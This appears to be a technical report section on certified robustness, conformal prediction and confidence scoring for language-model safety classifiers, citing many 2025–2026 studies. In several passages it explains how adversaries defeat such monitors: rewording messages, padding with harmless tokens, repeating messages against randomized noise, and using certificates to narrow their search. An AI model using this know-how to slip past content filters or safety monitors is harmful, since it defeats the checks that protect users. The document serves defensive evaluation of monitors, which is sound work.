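Proofs about altered inputs usually limit the distance between the original and the altered version. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these numbers, and the adversary may choose any version within a radius r. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With a radius of 0.25, the adversary could change one number by 0.25 or all of them by about 0.0006.

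A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can alter a verdict, or that none can move a score outside certain limits. For large models, the usual way to get one is randomized smoothing. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to every number in the input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and averages the results. If two images are close together, most of their noisy copies could have come from either one, so the two averages can't differ much, however erratic the classifier is on single copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the average score for the original is p, the average for any version within radius r lies between

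Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the limits are 0.78 and 0.96. With two classes, the verdict can't change while the lower limit is above 0.5, which here holds up to a radius of 0.64. The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works. In practice developers estimate p from a finite number of copies, so they allow for sampling error, and the certificate holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9%.

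Emde and colleagues turn these limits on single scores into limits on calibration. They consider only verdicts that the adversary can't change, so an attack doesn't affect which ones are right. The Brier score is worst when the adversary pushes the confidence of every right verdict down to its lower limit l and that of every wrong verdict up to its upper limit u. The worst possible Brier score is then the average over all verdicts of (1 − l)² for each right one and u² for each wrong one.

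Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts at 0.9 confidence and 90 of them are right. The verdicts are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.090. If altered inputs can move each confidence only between 0.78 and 0.96, the worst Brier score is 0.135. The ECE can rise much further. With bins of width 0.1, lowering the right verdicts to 0.78 and raising the wrong ones to 0.96 puts them in separate bins with gaps of 0.22 and 0.96, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.96, or about 0.29.

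Finding the worst ECE is usually harder than this. If the limits are so narrow that no score can leave its bin, lowering the right verdicts and raising the wrong ones partly cancel out, and the adversary does better to move all the scores in the same direction. Emde and colleagues therefore write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each verdict n and bin m, a variable a(n,m) is 1 if the verdict goes into that bin and 0 otherwise, and z(n,m) is its confidence there. With c(n) equal to 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the program maximizes

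(1/N) × Σ_m |Σ_n a(n,m) × (c(n) − z(n,m))|.

Each verdict must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must fit both the bin and the certified limits.

The Brier formula is a true upper bound, given the limits on each score. The ECE result is weaker because the solver finds only approximate solutions. The ECE figure is the worst case the solver found, and a worse one may exist. A simpler search by gradient ascent found values up to about 0.2 lower, so the figure depends heavily on the quality of the search.

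The experiments used CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On both, the certified Brier score of lightly smoothed models roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25, while that of more heavily smoothed models rose by less than half. For CIFAR-10 models already trained to resist attacks, the worst ECE found was 0.11 at a radius of 0.05, 0.28 at 0.2 and 0.56 at 1.0. A radius of 0.2 is tiny, slightly less than the effect of changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by one step out of 255. The figures leave out pictures whose predicted class couldn't be certified, and they apply to a fixed set of pictures, so they don't cover a change in the base rate.

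*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that takes less computation, with no noisy copies or retraining, on 11 medical image tasks at a radius of 0.1. For each confidence bin, the method bounds the calibration error by adding the measured calibration gap, an allowance for sampling error, and the radius times the steepest rate at which confidence changes among the images in that bin. But it measures this rate only at the original images, and the rate may be higher nearby, so the bound can be lower than the true error. With ResNet-18, a standard network, the bound held in at least 95% of bins on the eight ordinary tasks, but in only 23% to 57% on the three tasks where the test images differed from the earlier ones. Even on the ordinary tasks the bound was loose, differing from the measured error by 0.44 to 0.59 on average.

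### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single label with a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method can be used whether or not the classifier's score is a true probability.

The developer first sets aside labelled examples that were not used in training, say 99 messages. The developer then records the score that the classifier gave to each message's true label and takes the tenth lowest as the threshold. For a new message, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at least as high as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, a message with a harm score of 0.2 gets the set {benign}. One with a harm score of 0.4 gets {benign, harmful}, because both labels reach the threshold, and an analyst might choose to read it.

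The 90% guarantee comes from counting ranks. With the new message, there are 100 true-label scores. If the new message is the same kind of message as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the true label only when the new score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10%. The guarantee holds for any classifier, although a bad one will produce many sets that contain both labels.

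The argument needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 messages is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Rewording a message to get past the classifier violates this assumption, because it pushes the message's true-label score towards the bottom. If every sender can do this, the miss rate can rise from 10% to 100%.

The guarantee is also an average over all messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that gives every message the set {benign} covers the true label 99% of the time but catches no harmful messages. An organisation can avoid this by using 99 messages known to be harmful to set a separate threshold for the label "harmful". At least 90% of harmful messages will then have "harmful" in their set. This guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, because the threshold depends only on harmful messages, but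 it fails if the senders reword them.

### Restoring the guarantee with noise

Randomized smoothing can restore the guarantee for small changes to the input. The simplest method, from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), adds a separate random draw of noise to each held-out example and each new input, then proceeds as before. The method adds noise in the same way to every example, so the examples remain exchangeable and the guarantee holds for unaltered inputs.

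For an altered input, let β be the probability, over its own noise, that the original version's set would contain the true label. The smoothing formula puts the same probability for the altered version at no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). This expression is a convex function of β, so by Jensen's inequality its average over inputs is at least its value at the average β. The average β is at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted miss rate. Coverage under attack is therefore at least

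Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ).

With α = 10%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the guarantee under attack is 78%. To guarantee 90% under attack, the developer aims for 96.3% on unaltered inputs, which the formula reduces to 90%. The table applies this to 99 held-out examples.

| Radius | Guarantee under attack if the developer aims for 90% | Aim needed to guarantee 90% | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 10th lowest score |
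| 0.25 | 78% | 96.3% | 3rd lowest |
| 0.5 | 61% | 98.9% | Lowest |
| 0.75 | 41% | 99.7% | None: every set contains every label |

A lower threshold admits more labels, so robust prediction sets are larger and less informative. The noise also makes the classifier less certain, which enlarges the sets further. Zargarbashi and colleagues show this growth in a related task, marking the parts of a street scene where pedestrians might be while missing no more than 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Protection at a radius of only 0.06 increased the marked area from 19% to 25% of the image, though pedestrians filled 1.6% of it.

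The one-sample method's advantage is speed. Earlier smoothing methods estimated an average score for every input, and the most efficient of them needed about 64 to 128 noisy copies of each input to produce equally small sets. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a large model, processing one copy of each picture took 33 seconds on an H100 processor, and processing 128 copies of each took 71 minutes.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Coverage holds only on average over the noise, and the same picture can get quite different sets on different draws. An adversary who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, just as an opponent who sees the forecast first can defeat a randomized forecaster. Fresh noise also does little against a sender who can repeat a message. If a message is labeled "harmful" in 90% of draws, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies avoids the label.

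### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, apply a similar idea to certificates for verdicts. A standard smoothing certificate in their experiments takes 2,000 runs of the model for each input, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They replace the 1,950 runs with a single run on a noisy copy of the input, and approve the verdict if the model's confidence on that copy is above a threshold.

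The quick check's threshold is set using 200 to 500 unlabelled examples. Running the full certificate once on each example shows which verdicts an adversary might be able to change. Only these can lead to a false approval, where the quick check approves a verdict that the adversary has changed. The threshold is the lowest one at which the quick check approves such examples rarely enough. To keep false approvals under attack below 5% of inputs at a radius of 0.14, the smoothing formula requires a limit of about 2.7% on the unaltered examples.

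On ImageNet at that radius, the quick check approved 56% of verdicts using 51 runs per picture, while the full certificate approved 70% using 2,000. Running the full certificate on everything the quick check rejected raised the approved share to 72%, including false approvals, and the average to 829 runs per picture. The quick check's approval rate also falls faster as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.5, it was 29%, compared with 55% for the full certificate.

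Limiting false approvals to 5% of all inputs is too lenient for rare harms. If 1% of messages are harmful and only their senders alter anything, the guarantee would hold even if every harmful message were approved, because false approvals can't exceed 1% of traffic. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to each class separately, and suggest using the method where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. A security team would need to set the threshold using only harmful examples.

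### How much security a certificate gives

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate gives the distance within which the verdict stays the same, but it doesn't show that the verdict is right or that nobody has already altered the input. A fraudulent email that someone has reworded until it passes as benign may sit well inside the benign region, so its "benign" verdict can be certified. In their simplest example, a classifier that gives every input the same label can certify all its verdicts. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so they want only trusted users to have access to them.

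Their second objection concerns the choice of distance, since an attacker doesn't have to make changes that are small by the defender's measure. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 picture by one step out of 255 is very hard to see, but it moves the picture a distance of 1.5, well outside the radii that these methods usually certify. Rotating a picture slightly can move it much further.

Text fits the small-change model even less well. Words have no colour values to adjust, so developers smooth text with random edits, such as replacing or masking words, and measure the change an adversary may make by the number of edits. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* includes a test in which a classifier sorts news articles into four topics and the adversary may insert a few tokens (words or pieces of words).

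| Tokens inserted | Verdicts approved by the full certificate | Verdicts approved by the quick check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 71% |
| 2 | 78% | 45% |
| 3 | 62% | 24% |
| 4 | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 15% | 4.5% |

A spammer who pads a message with a paragraph of harmless words inserts far more than five tokens, and one who asks a language model to rewrite the message may change nearly every token. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends certificates to attacks that change both text and continuous data such as images, but the certificates still cover only a limited number of text edits.

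The proofs also start from an unaltered original, but many harmful messages don't have one. The proxy method, for instance, assumes that the adversary doesn't control where the originals come from. A fraudster who writes a message from scratch hasn't perturbed anything, and may have produced a kind of fraud that is absent from the held-out examples.

A bounded guarantee still rules out some failures. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make organisations complacent about everything outside the bound. They offer no measurements to support that prediction. Bounded guarantees are most useful when the attacker has to keep the original nearly intact. Someone reposting a banned photograph wants it to stay recognisable, and a certificate can rule out the smallest alterations, leaving only larger ones that other checks may catch more easily. Likewise, a text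 filter with a two-token certificate on most of its "harmful" verdicts would stop senders from escaping those verdicts by adding one or two words. But a fraudster loses very little by rewriting a whole email, so for newly written text these certificates rule out only attacks that a capable sender doesn't need.

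## Ways to get a graded confidence score from a language model

The proofs assume that the classifier already produces a score. A language model normally outputs text, so a developer who uses one as the classifier has to choose a way to get a score from it. The methods give different scores for the same message, and some of them aren't probabilities of harm.

In this example, a developer prompts a model to label a text message "safe" or "unsafe". The message reads "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the £1.99 customs fee within 24 hours", followed by a link.

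### Reading the probability of the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose that after the prompt, "unsafe" has a probability of 0.72, "safe" has 0.18, and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The developer ignores the other tokens and rescales:

harm score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe")) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

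Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, score safety classifiers this way. They end the prompt with the start of a formatted answer, so the verdict has to come next. The two label probabilities then add up to nearly 1 before any rescaling. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation models, takes two numbers from the same probabilities: the probability of flagging the item, and the larger of the two label probabilities, which is the confidence in the verdict. Both are 0.80 for the parcel message, but they differ whenever the verdict is "safe".

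The method needs almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates the token probabilities, but some companies don't reveal them. *Safety-Flag* could report only verdicts and stated confidence for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, because its interface doesn't provide these probabilities.

Strictly, the score is the probability that the model will write "unsafe" after this particular prompt. Guard models, which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe, usually learn to predict just this one token. The usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, so it pushes the probability towards the share of similar training messages that were harmful. The score therefore depends on the training set's base rate. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tries the reverse approach with LLaDA-Guard, a model that estimates how well each label explains the whole text and uses the difference as the score. Its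 ECE was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, which predicts the label directly.

### Asking for a number

A developer who can see only the model's text can ask the model for a number, such as the probability from 0 to 100 that the message is harmful. Tian and colleagues (2023) wrote a version of this prompt for question answering that asks for the model's best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Kim and Kang (2026) still use it in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

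That wording gives the model's confidence in its answer, not the probability of harm. If the model labels a birthday greeting "safe" with a confidence of 95, an analyst who sorts messages by this number will open the greeting before the parcel message. The prompt should ask for the probability of harm, or the developer should convert the reply into that probability.

The confidence number a model states seems to reflect some evaluation of its answer beyond the token probabilities, although that evaluation can be poor. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it answered questions and rated its confidence. They found a representation of confidence at the line break immediately after the answer, before the model writes its rating. When they replaced a high-confidence answer's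 activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence answer, the model's stated confidence fell. The activations there also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

A confidence scale from 0 to 100 is much coarser in practice than it looks. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on this scale across three sets of questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than 0 to 100 did. When the scale started at 60, replies still clustered near the top.

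Coarse scales work especially poorly for rare harms. In the running example, with a base rate of 1%, unflagged messages should have a harm score of about 0.1%. A scale of whole percentages can't represent this, and on a scale from 0 to 20 the first step above zero is 5%, just above the analyst's threshold of 4.8%.

Token probabilities can make a rating finer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask the model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 9. They don't use the digit that the model would write. They take the probabilities of all ten digits, rescaled to add up to 1, and compute the average:

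expected rating = Σ k × P(k).

If the model assigns the parcel message probabilities of 0.05 for a rating of 6, 0.50 for 7, 0.30 for 8 and 0.15 for 9, the expected rating is 7.55, while the most likely digit is 7. Zhang and colleagues also run a second prompt that grades how benign the request is, reverse that scale and average the two scores. A benign rating of 2.15 becomes 9 − 2.15 = 6.85, so the final score is 7.2.

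*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested language models on picking which of two AI responses people preferred. Using the average of a model's rating distribution was more accurate than using its most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons, and much of the gain came from breaking ties.

Dividing 7.55 by 9 gives 0.84, but this number combines how bad the message seems with how sure the model is, so it isn't a probability of harm. A message with half its probability on 0 and half on 9 might be completely innocent or a serious fraud, and it scores 4.5. A message with half on 4 and half on 5 is certainly a little suspicious, and it also scores 4.5. The analyst would probably want to treat these two messages differently.

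### Counting repeated answers

Another option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses tokens, and count the labels. If eight of ten answers are "unsafe", the harm score is 0.8. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared agreement between repeated answers with the model's stated confidence in question answering. Repeated sampling works with any model that returns text, but ten answers cost ten times as much as one.

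For a model that gives its label immediately, sampling repeated answers is an inefficient way to estimate the token probability. Under ordinary sampling, "unsafe" comes up in proportion to its probability, so ten answers estimate a probability of 0.80 with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 0.13. Repeated sampling is useful mainly when the token probabilities are hidden or the model reasons before it answers. Ten answers give only 11 possible scores, and the lowest above zero is 0.1, so with a threshold of 4.8%, the analyst has to open every message that gets even one "unsafe" label.

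Counting is harder when the answers are free text. Say the developer asks what the sender of the parcel message wants, and the five replies are "to steal card details", "to phish for payment data", "to get a card number", "to collect a customs fee" and "to collect a delivery charge". All five are worded differently, but they express only two ideas. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before it measures their spread. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) credits the method to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), who extended it to detect made-up answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) groups two answers when a separate language model finds that each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

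semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × log₂ p_c.

The groups here have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. Counting the five wordings separately would give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers. If all five answers meant the same thing, the semantic entropy would be 0.

When the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", each label is its own group. Eight "unsafe" answers out of ten give an entropy of 0.72 bits, and so do two out of ten. Entropy is therefore less informative than the count, because it doesn't show which label is more common. It measures uncertainty, so it is low even when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* tested entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58.

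Confidence scores also depend on how answers are sampled. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which implies near certainty. But five samples from the same model gave D, A, B, D and C, with a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. Five draws from the first distribution would almost surely all be D, so the samples must have come from a different prompt or a more random sampling setting. The gap between the two entropies may reflect that change as much as the model's uncertainty.

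### Asking whether the verdict is right

P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), checks an answer the model has already given. The developer shows the model the message and its verdict, asks whether the verdict is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". This takes a second run of the model. It also usually requires access to token probabilities, although in some studies the model writes the probability as a number instead.

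P(True) measures confidence in the verdict. If the model labels the parcel message "unsafe" and P(True) is 0.9, the harm score is also 0.9, but if the verdict is "safe", the developer has to subtract P(True) from 1 to get the harm score. This conversion works only with two labels. If a guard model chooses among "fraud", "spam" and "safe", a confidence of 0.6 in "safe" leaves 0.4 for the other two together but doesn't show how to divide it between them. An analyst who cares much more about fraud than spam would need a separate score for each.

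Models also tend to rate their own answers too highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by presenting the same answer both as the model's own and as the user's. A developer could therefore present the model's verdict as someone else's before asking for a confidence score, or have a different model rate it.

### Training a probe on the activations

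A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on another model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. In the simplest kind, the developer takes the activations x at one layer and fits a weight for each number:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The developer needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples, but after training a probe costs very little to run if the model is processing the text anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports better detection of misuse than with a separate language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

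A probe's score measures whatever its training labels record. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had judged a pair of AI responses correctly, using the Brier score as the loss. On Llama 70B's verdicts about objectively correct answers, the probe's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.202 for agreement among ten answers. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset, while the other methods had none. On a harder dataset that it was not trained on, its advantage over stated confidence was smaller (0.077 against 0.145). On an easier one, it was underconfident and did worse than stated confidence (0.067 against 0.045).

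In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect harm. Their labels mark harmful requests and harmful assistance in more than a million pieces of recorded sessions with AI agents. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a language model that read the text detected 72.7%. The probe ran on an extra processor and slowed the main model's output by 0.6%.

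At a base rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 16% of the probe's flags would be right, compared with 13% of the text monitor's. The probe would find many more of the attacks, but the share of false alarms in the analyst's queue would be nearly as high.

The table applies each method to the parcel message, using ten answers for the two sampling methods and a made-up probe score.

| Method | Result | Access needed | Cost | Scale | What the number measures |
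|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.80 | Token probabilities | One short run | Nearly continuous | Chance that the model writes "unsafe" |
| Verbalized number | 85 | Text | A few extra tokens | 101 values, few used | Harm or correctness, depending on the prompt |
| Expected rating | 7.55 out of 9 | Token probabilities | One or two short runs | Nearly continuous | Average grade for maliciousness |
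| Agreement | 0.8 | Text | Ten runs | 11 values | How often the model gives the label "unsafe" |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 bits | Text | Ten runs, plus grouping for free text | 6 values for two labels | Spread of the answers |
| P(True) | 0.9 | Usually token probabilities | A second run | Nearly continuous | Confidence that the verdict is right |
| Probe | 0.7 | Activations and labelled examples | Training, then very little | Nearly continuous | Whatever the training labels record |

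### What reasoning does to the score

Many models now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This often makes the verdict more accurate, but it can ruin the token probability as a graded score. Chegini and colleagues stopped a model after each token of its reasoning and read the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end.

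The final probability depends on the reasoning that comes before it. If the reasoning ends with "this is a phishing attempt", the next label will almost certainly be "unsafe", whatever doubts the model might have expressed in another run. The overall probability is an average over all the reasoning r that the model could have written:

P("unsafe" | message) = Σ P(r | message) × P("unsafe" | message, r).

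Suppose the model's reasoning concludes that the parcel message is a fraud in 80% of runs, and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label that matches its conclusion. The average probability of the fraud label across runs is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79, but any single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01. Because the uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes, recovering it takes several runs.

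When a model reasons before giving a score, benign messages whose reasoning went wrong score as high as real frauds, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes many frauds. Chegini and colleagues measured this effect in a Llama model trained for safety classification. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the model detected 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it, averaged over nine datasets. Reasoning still made the model more accurate at the default threshold.

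Ratings narrow in the same way when the model explains itself first. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single responses fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over the rating tokens gains little when nearly all the probability is on one of them.

An easy partial remedy is to score each item both with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Chegini and colleagues tried this on the related task of detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. On one COVID-19 dataset, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 27% without reasoning, 71% with it and 79% for the average. Reasoning helped on that dataset because it caused few false alarms to begin with, so a developer can't tell in advance which version will do better.

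### How good stated confidence is on questions

The main comparisons from 2026 test question answering, using questions that nobody rewrote to get past the models. The confidence scores estimate whether an answer is right, not whether an item is harmful. The comparisons measure how far a model's own scores can be trusted without an adversary, which is a reasonable upper limit on how far they can be trusted with one.

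*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 original multiple-choice questions, kept private so that models can't have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer was right. One human volunteer took the test once, with internet access and a minute per question.

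Two models had the best Brier score, 0.103, and the volunteer's was nearly as good. Five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. This baseline is demanding because it is easier to predict whether a guesser who is right 25% of the time will be correct than whether a model that is right 60% of the time will be. A fairer baseline is the score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy on every question, accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The table includes this figure for some of the results.

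| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

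Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the random guesser, but its confidence scores still contained useful information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were no better than repeating its average accuracy every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse than that. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so upgrading to a newer model won't necessarily improve an organisation's confidence scores.

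Good models can be badly overconfident on harder tasks. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved problems in geometric analysis (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model had to pick 100 conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks attempting them. An audit removed 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were unclearly stated. On the other 87, the mean stated probability was 0.617, but the model resolved only nine (0.103). The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

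| Stated probability | Problems | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The stated probabilities still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems given a probability of at least 75% were more than three times as likely to yield a result as the rest. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the model's true ranking ability could be anything from slight to very good.

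Part of the overconfidence comes from how the list was made. If a model's estimates contain random errors, keeping only those above 50% favors the ones that are too high. Scores in an analyst's queue can be too high for the same reason if only high-scoring messages are flagged.

### When repeated answers share an error

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the same 99 trivia questions, after dropping one from an initial 100. The methods used the confidence that each model stated with its answer, a P(True) score from a second request, and the share of three additional answers that matched the original.

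| Method | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: Brier | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |

Agreement was the most expensive method and ranked the answers worst. The differences between the other two are too small to interpret, since DeepSeek Flash made only nine mistakes and Claude Sonnet 5 eight. These counts were made after correcting errors in the automatic marking, which raised the models' measured accuracy from 86% and 88% to 91% and 92%. A model looks overconfident when its right answers are marked wrong, and a fraud classifier does too when an analyst mislabels a fraud as harmless.

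Three extra answers allow only four possible scores, which partly explains the poor ranking. The larger problem is that the answers aren't independent. If a model had an independent 30% chance of making the same mistake each time, four in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. But all three extra answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

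A much larger study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), found the same problem in 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but an exploratory check on newer Claude models also found confident errors. Some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so a second opinion from another company's model isn't fully independent.

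This matters more with an adversary, because a sender who has found wording that gets a "safe" verdict once will probably get it in most of ten repeats too. Agreement would then be high for the messages that the sender worked hardest on.

### Changes in wording

Small changes to a prompt can move a score across a threshold. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for the model's confidence. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. One rewording asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Subtracting that probability from 1 should give the original score, but the result differed by an average of 0.04 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.07 for Claude Sonnet 5. When a model states its own confidence, subtracting its confidence in a "safe" verdict from 1 therefore gives only an approximate harm score.

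Rewording the confidence prompt changes the ranking of the scores less than it changes how high they are. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between the confidences models stated before and after the prompt was changed. Smaller models were less stable. An analyst who always reviews the 200 highest-scoring messages would notice little difference, but one who reviews every message above a fixed threshold might get a much longer or shorter queue.

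Token probabilities can be even more sensitive to the prompt. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it did better than token probability measured after the bare question but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt.

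A developer should read the token probability using the same prompt that produced the verdict, and should recheck the classifier's threshold whenever that prompt changes. Published comparisons of confidence-scoring methods are hard to apply to a system that uses different prompts.

### From questions to messages

Coarse scales, shared errors and sensitivity to wording are likely to affect guard models that screen messages, because these findings concern how models produce numbers, not what the numbers are about. The size of the calibration error is much less likely to carry over. In most of these tests the models were right more than half the time, so the tests show little about whether a model can distinguish a 0.1% chance of harm from a 5% chance. Training can also change how a model uses the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*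 (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 5% of the confidences from three models were below 0.5 without extra training, and that this training could spread them out.

The method that works best for answering questions may not work best for safety classification. Chegini and colleagues compared token probabilities and stated confidence on the nine safety datasets, using the open reasoning model QwQ-32B. At a 1% false alarm rate and without reasoning, token probabilities detected 30.6% of unsafe items on average and stated confidence detected 10.0%. With reasoning, token probabilities detected 16.8% and stated confidence detected 15.5%.

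The two scores ranked items in much the same order overall, with an average correlation above 0.8, so the likely cause is the coarse scale. If 3% of benign messages score exactly 95, a threshold that keeps false alarms to 1% must be above 95, so it misses every harmful message that scored 95. On five of the nine datasets, stated confidence without reasoning detected nothing at the 1% limit. One was XSTest, where the same model's token probabilities detected 94.9%.

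## Correcting and training confidence scores

A developer can correct poor confidence scores by converting them with a formula fitted to labelled examples, or by training the model further to give better ones. Both can work very well on data that resembles the examples used.

### Temperature scaling

Most classifiers compute a raw score z before they compute a probability. With two classes, the harm score is

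σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

so z is the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A raw score of 6.9 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 0.999.

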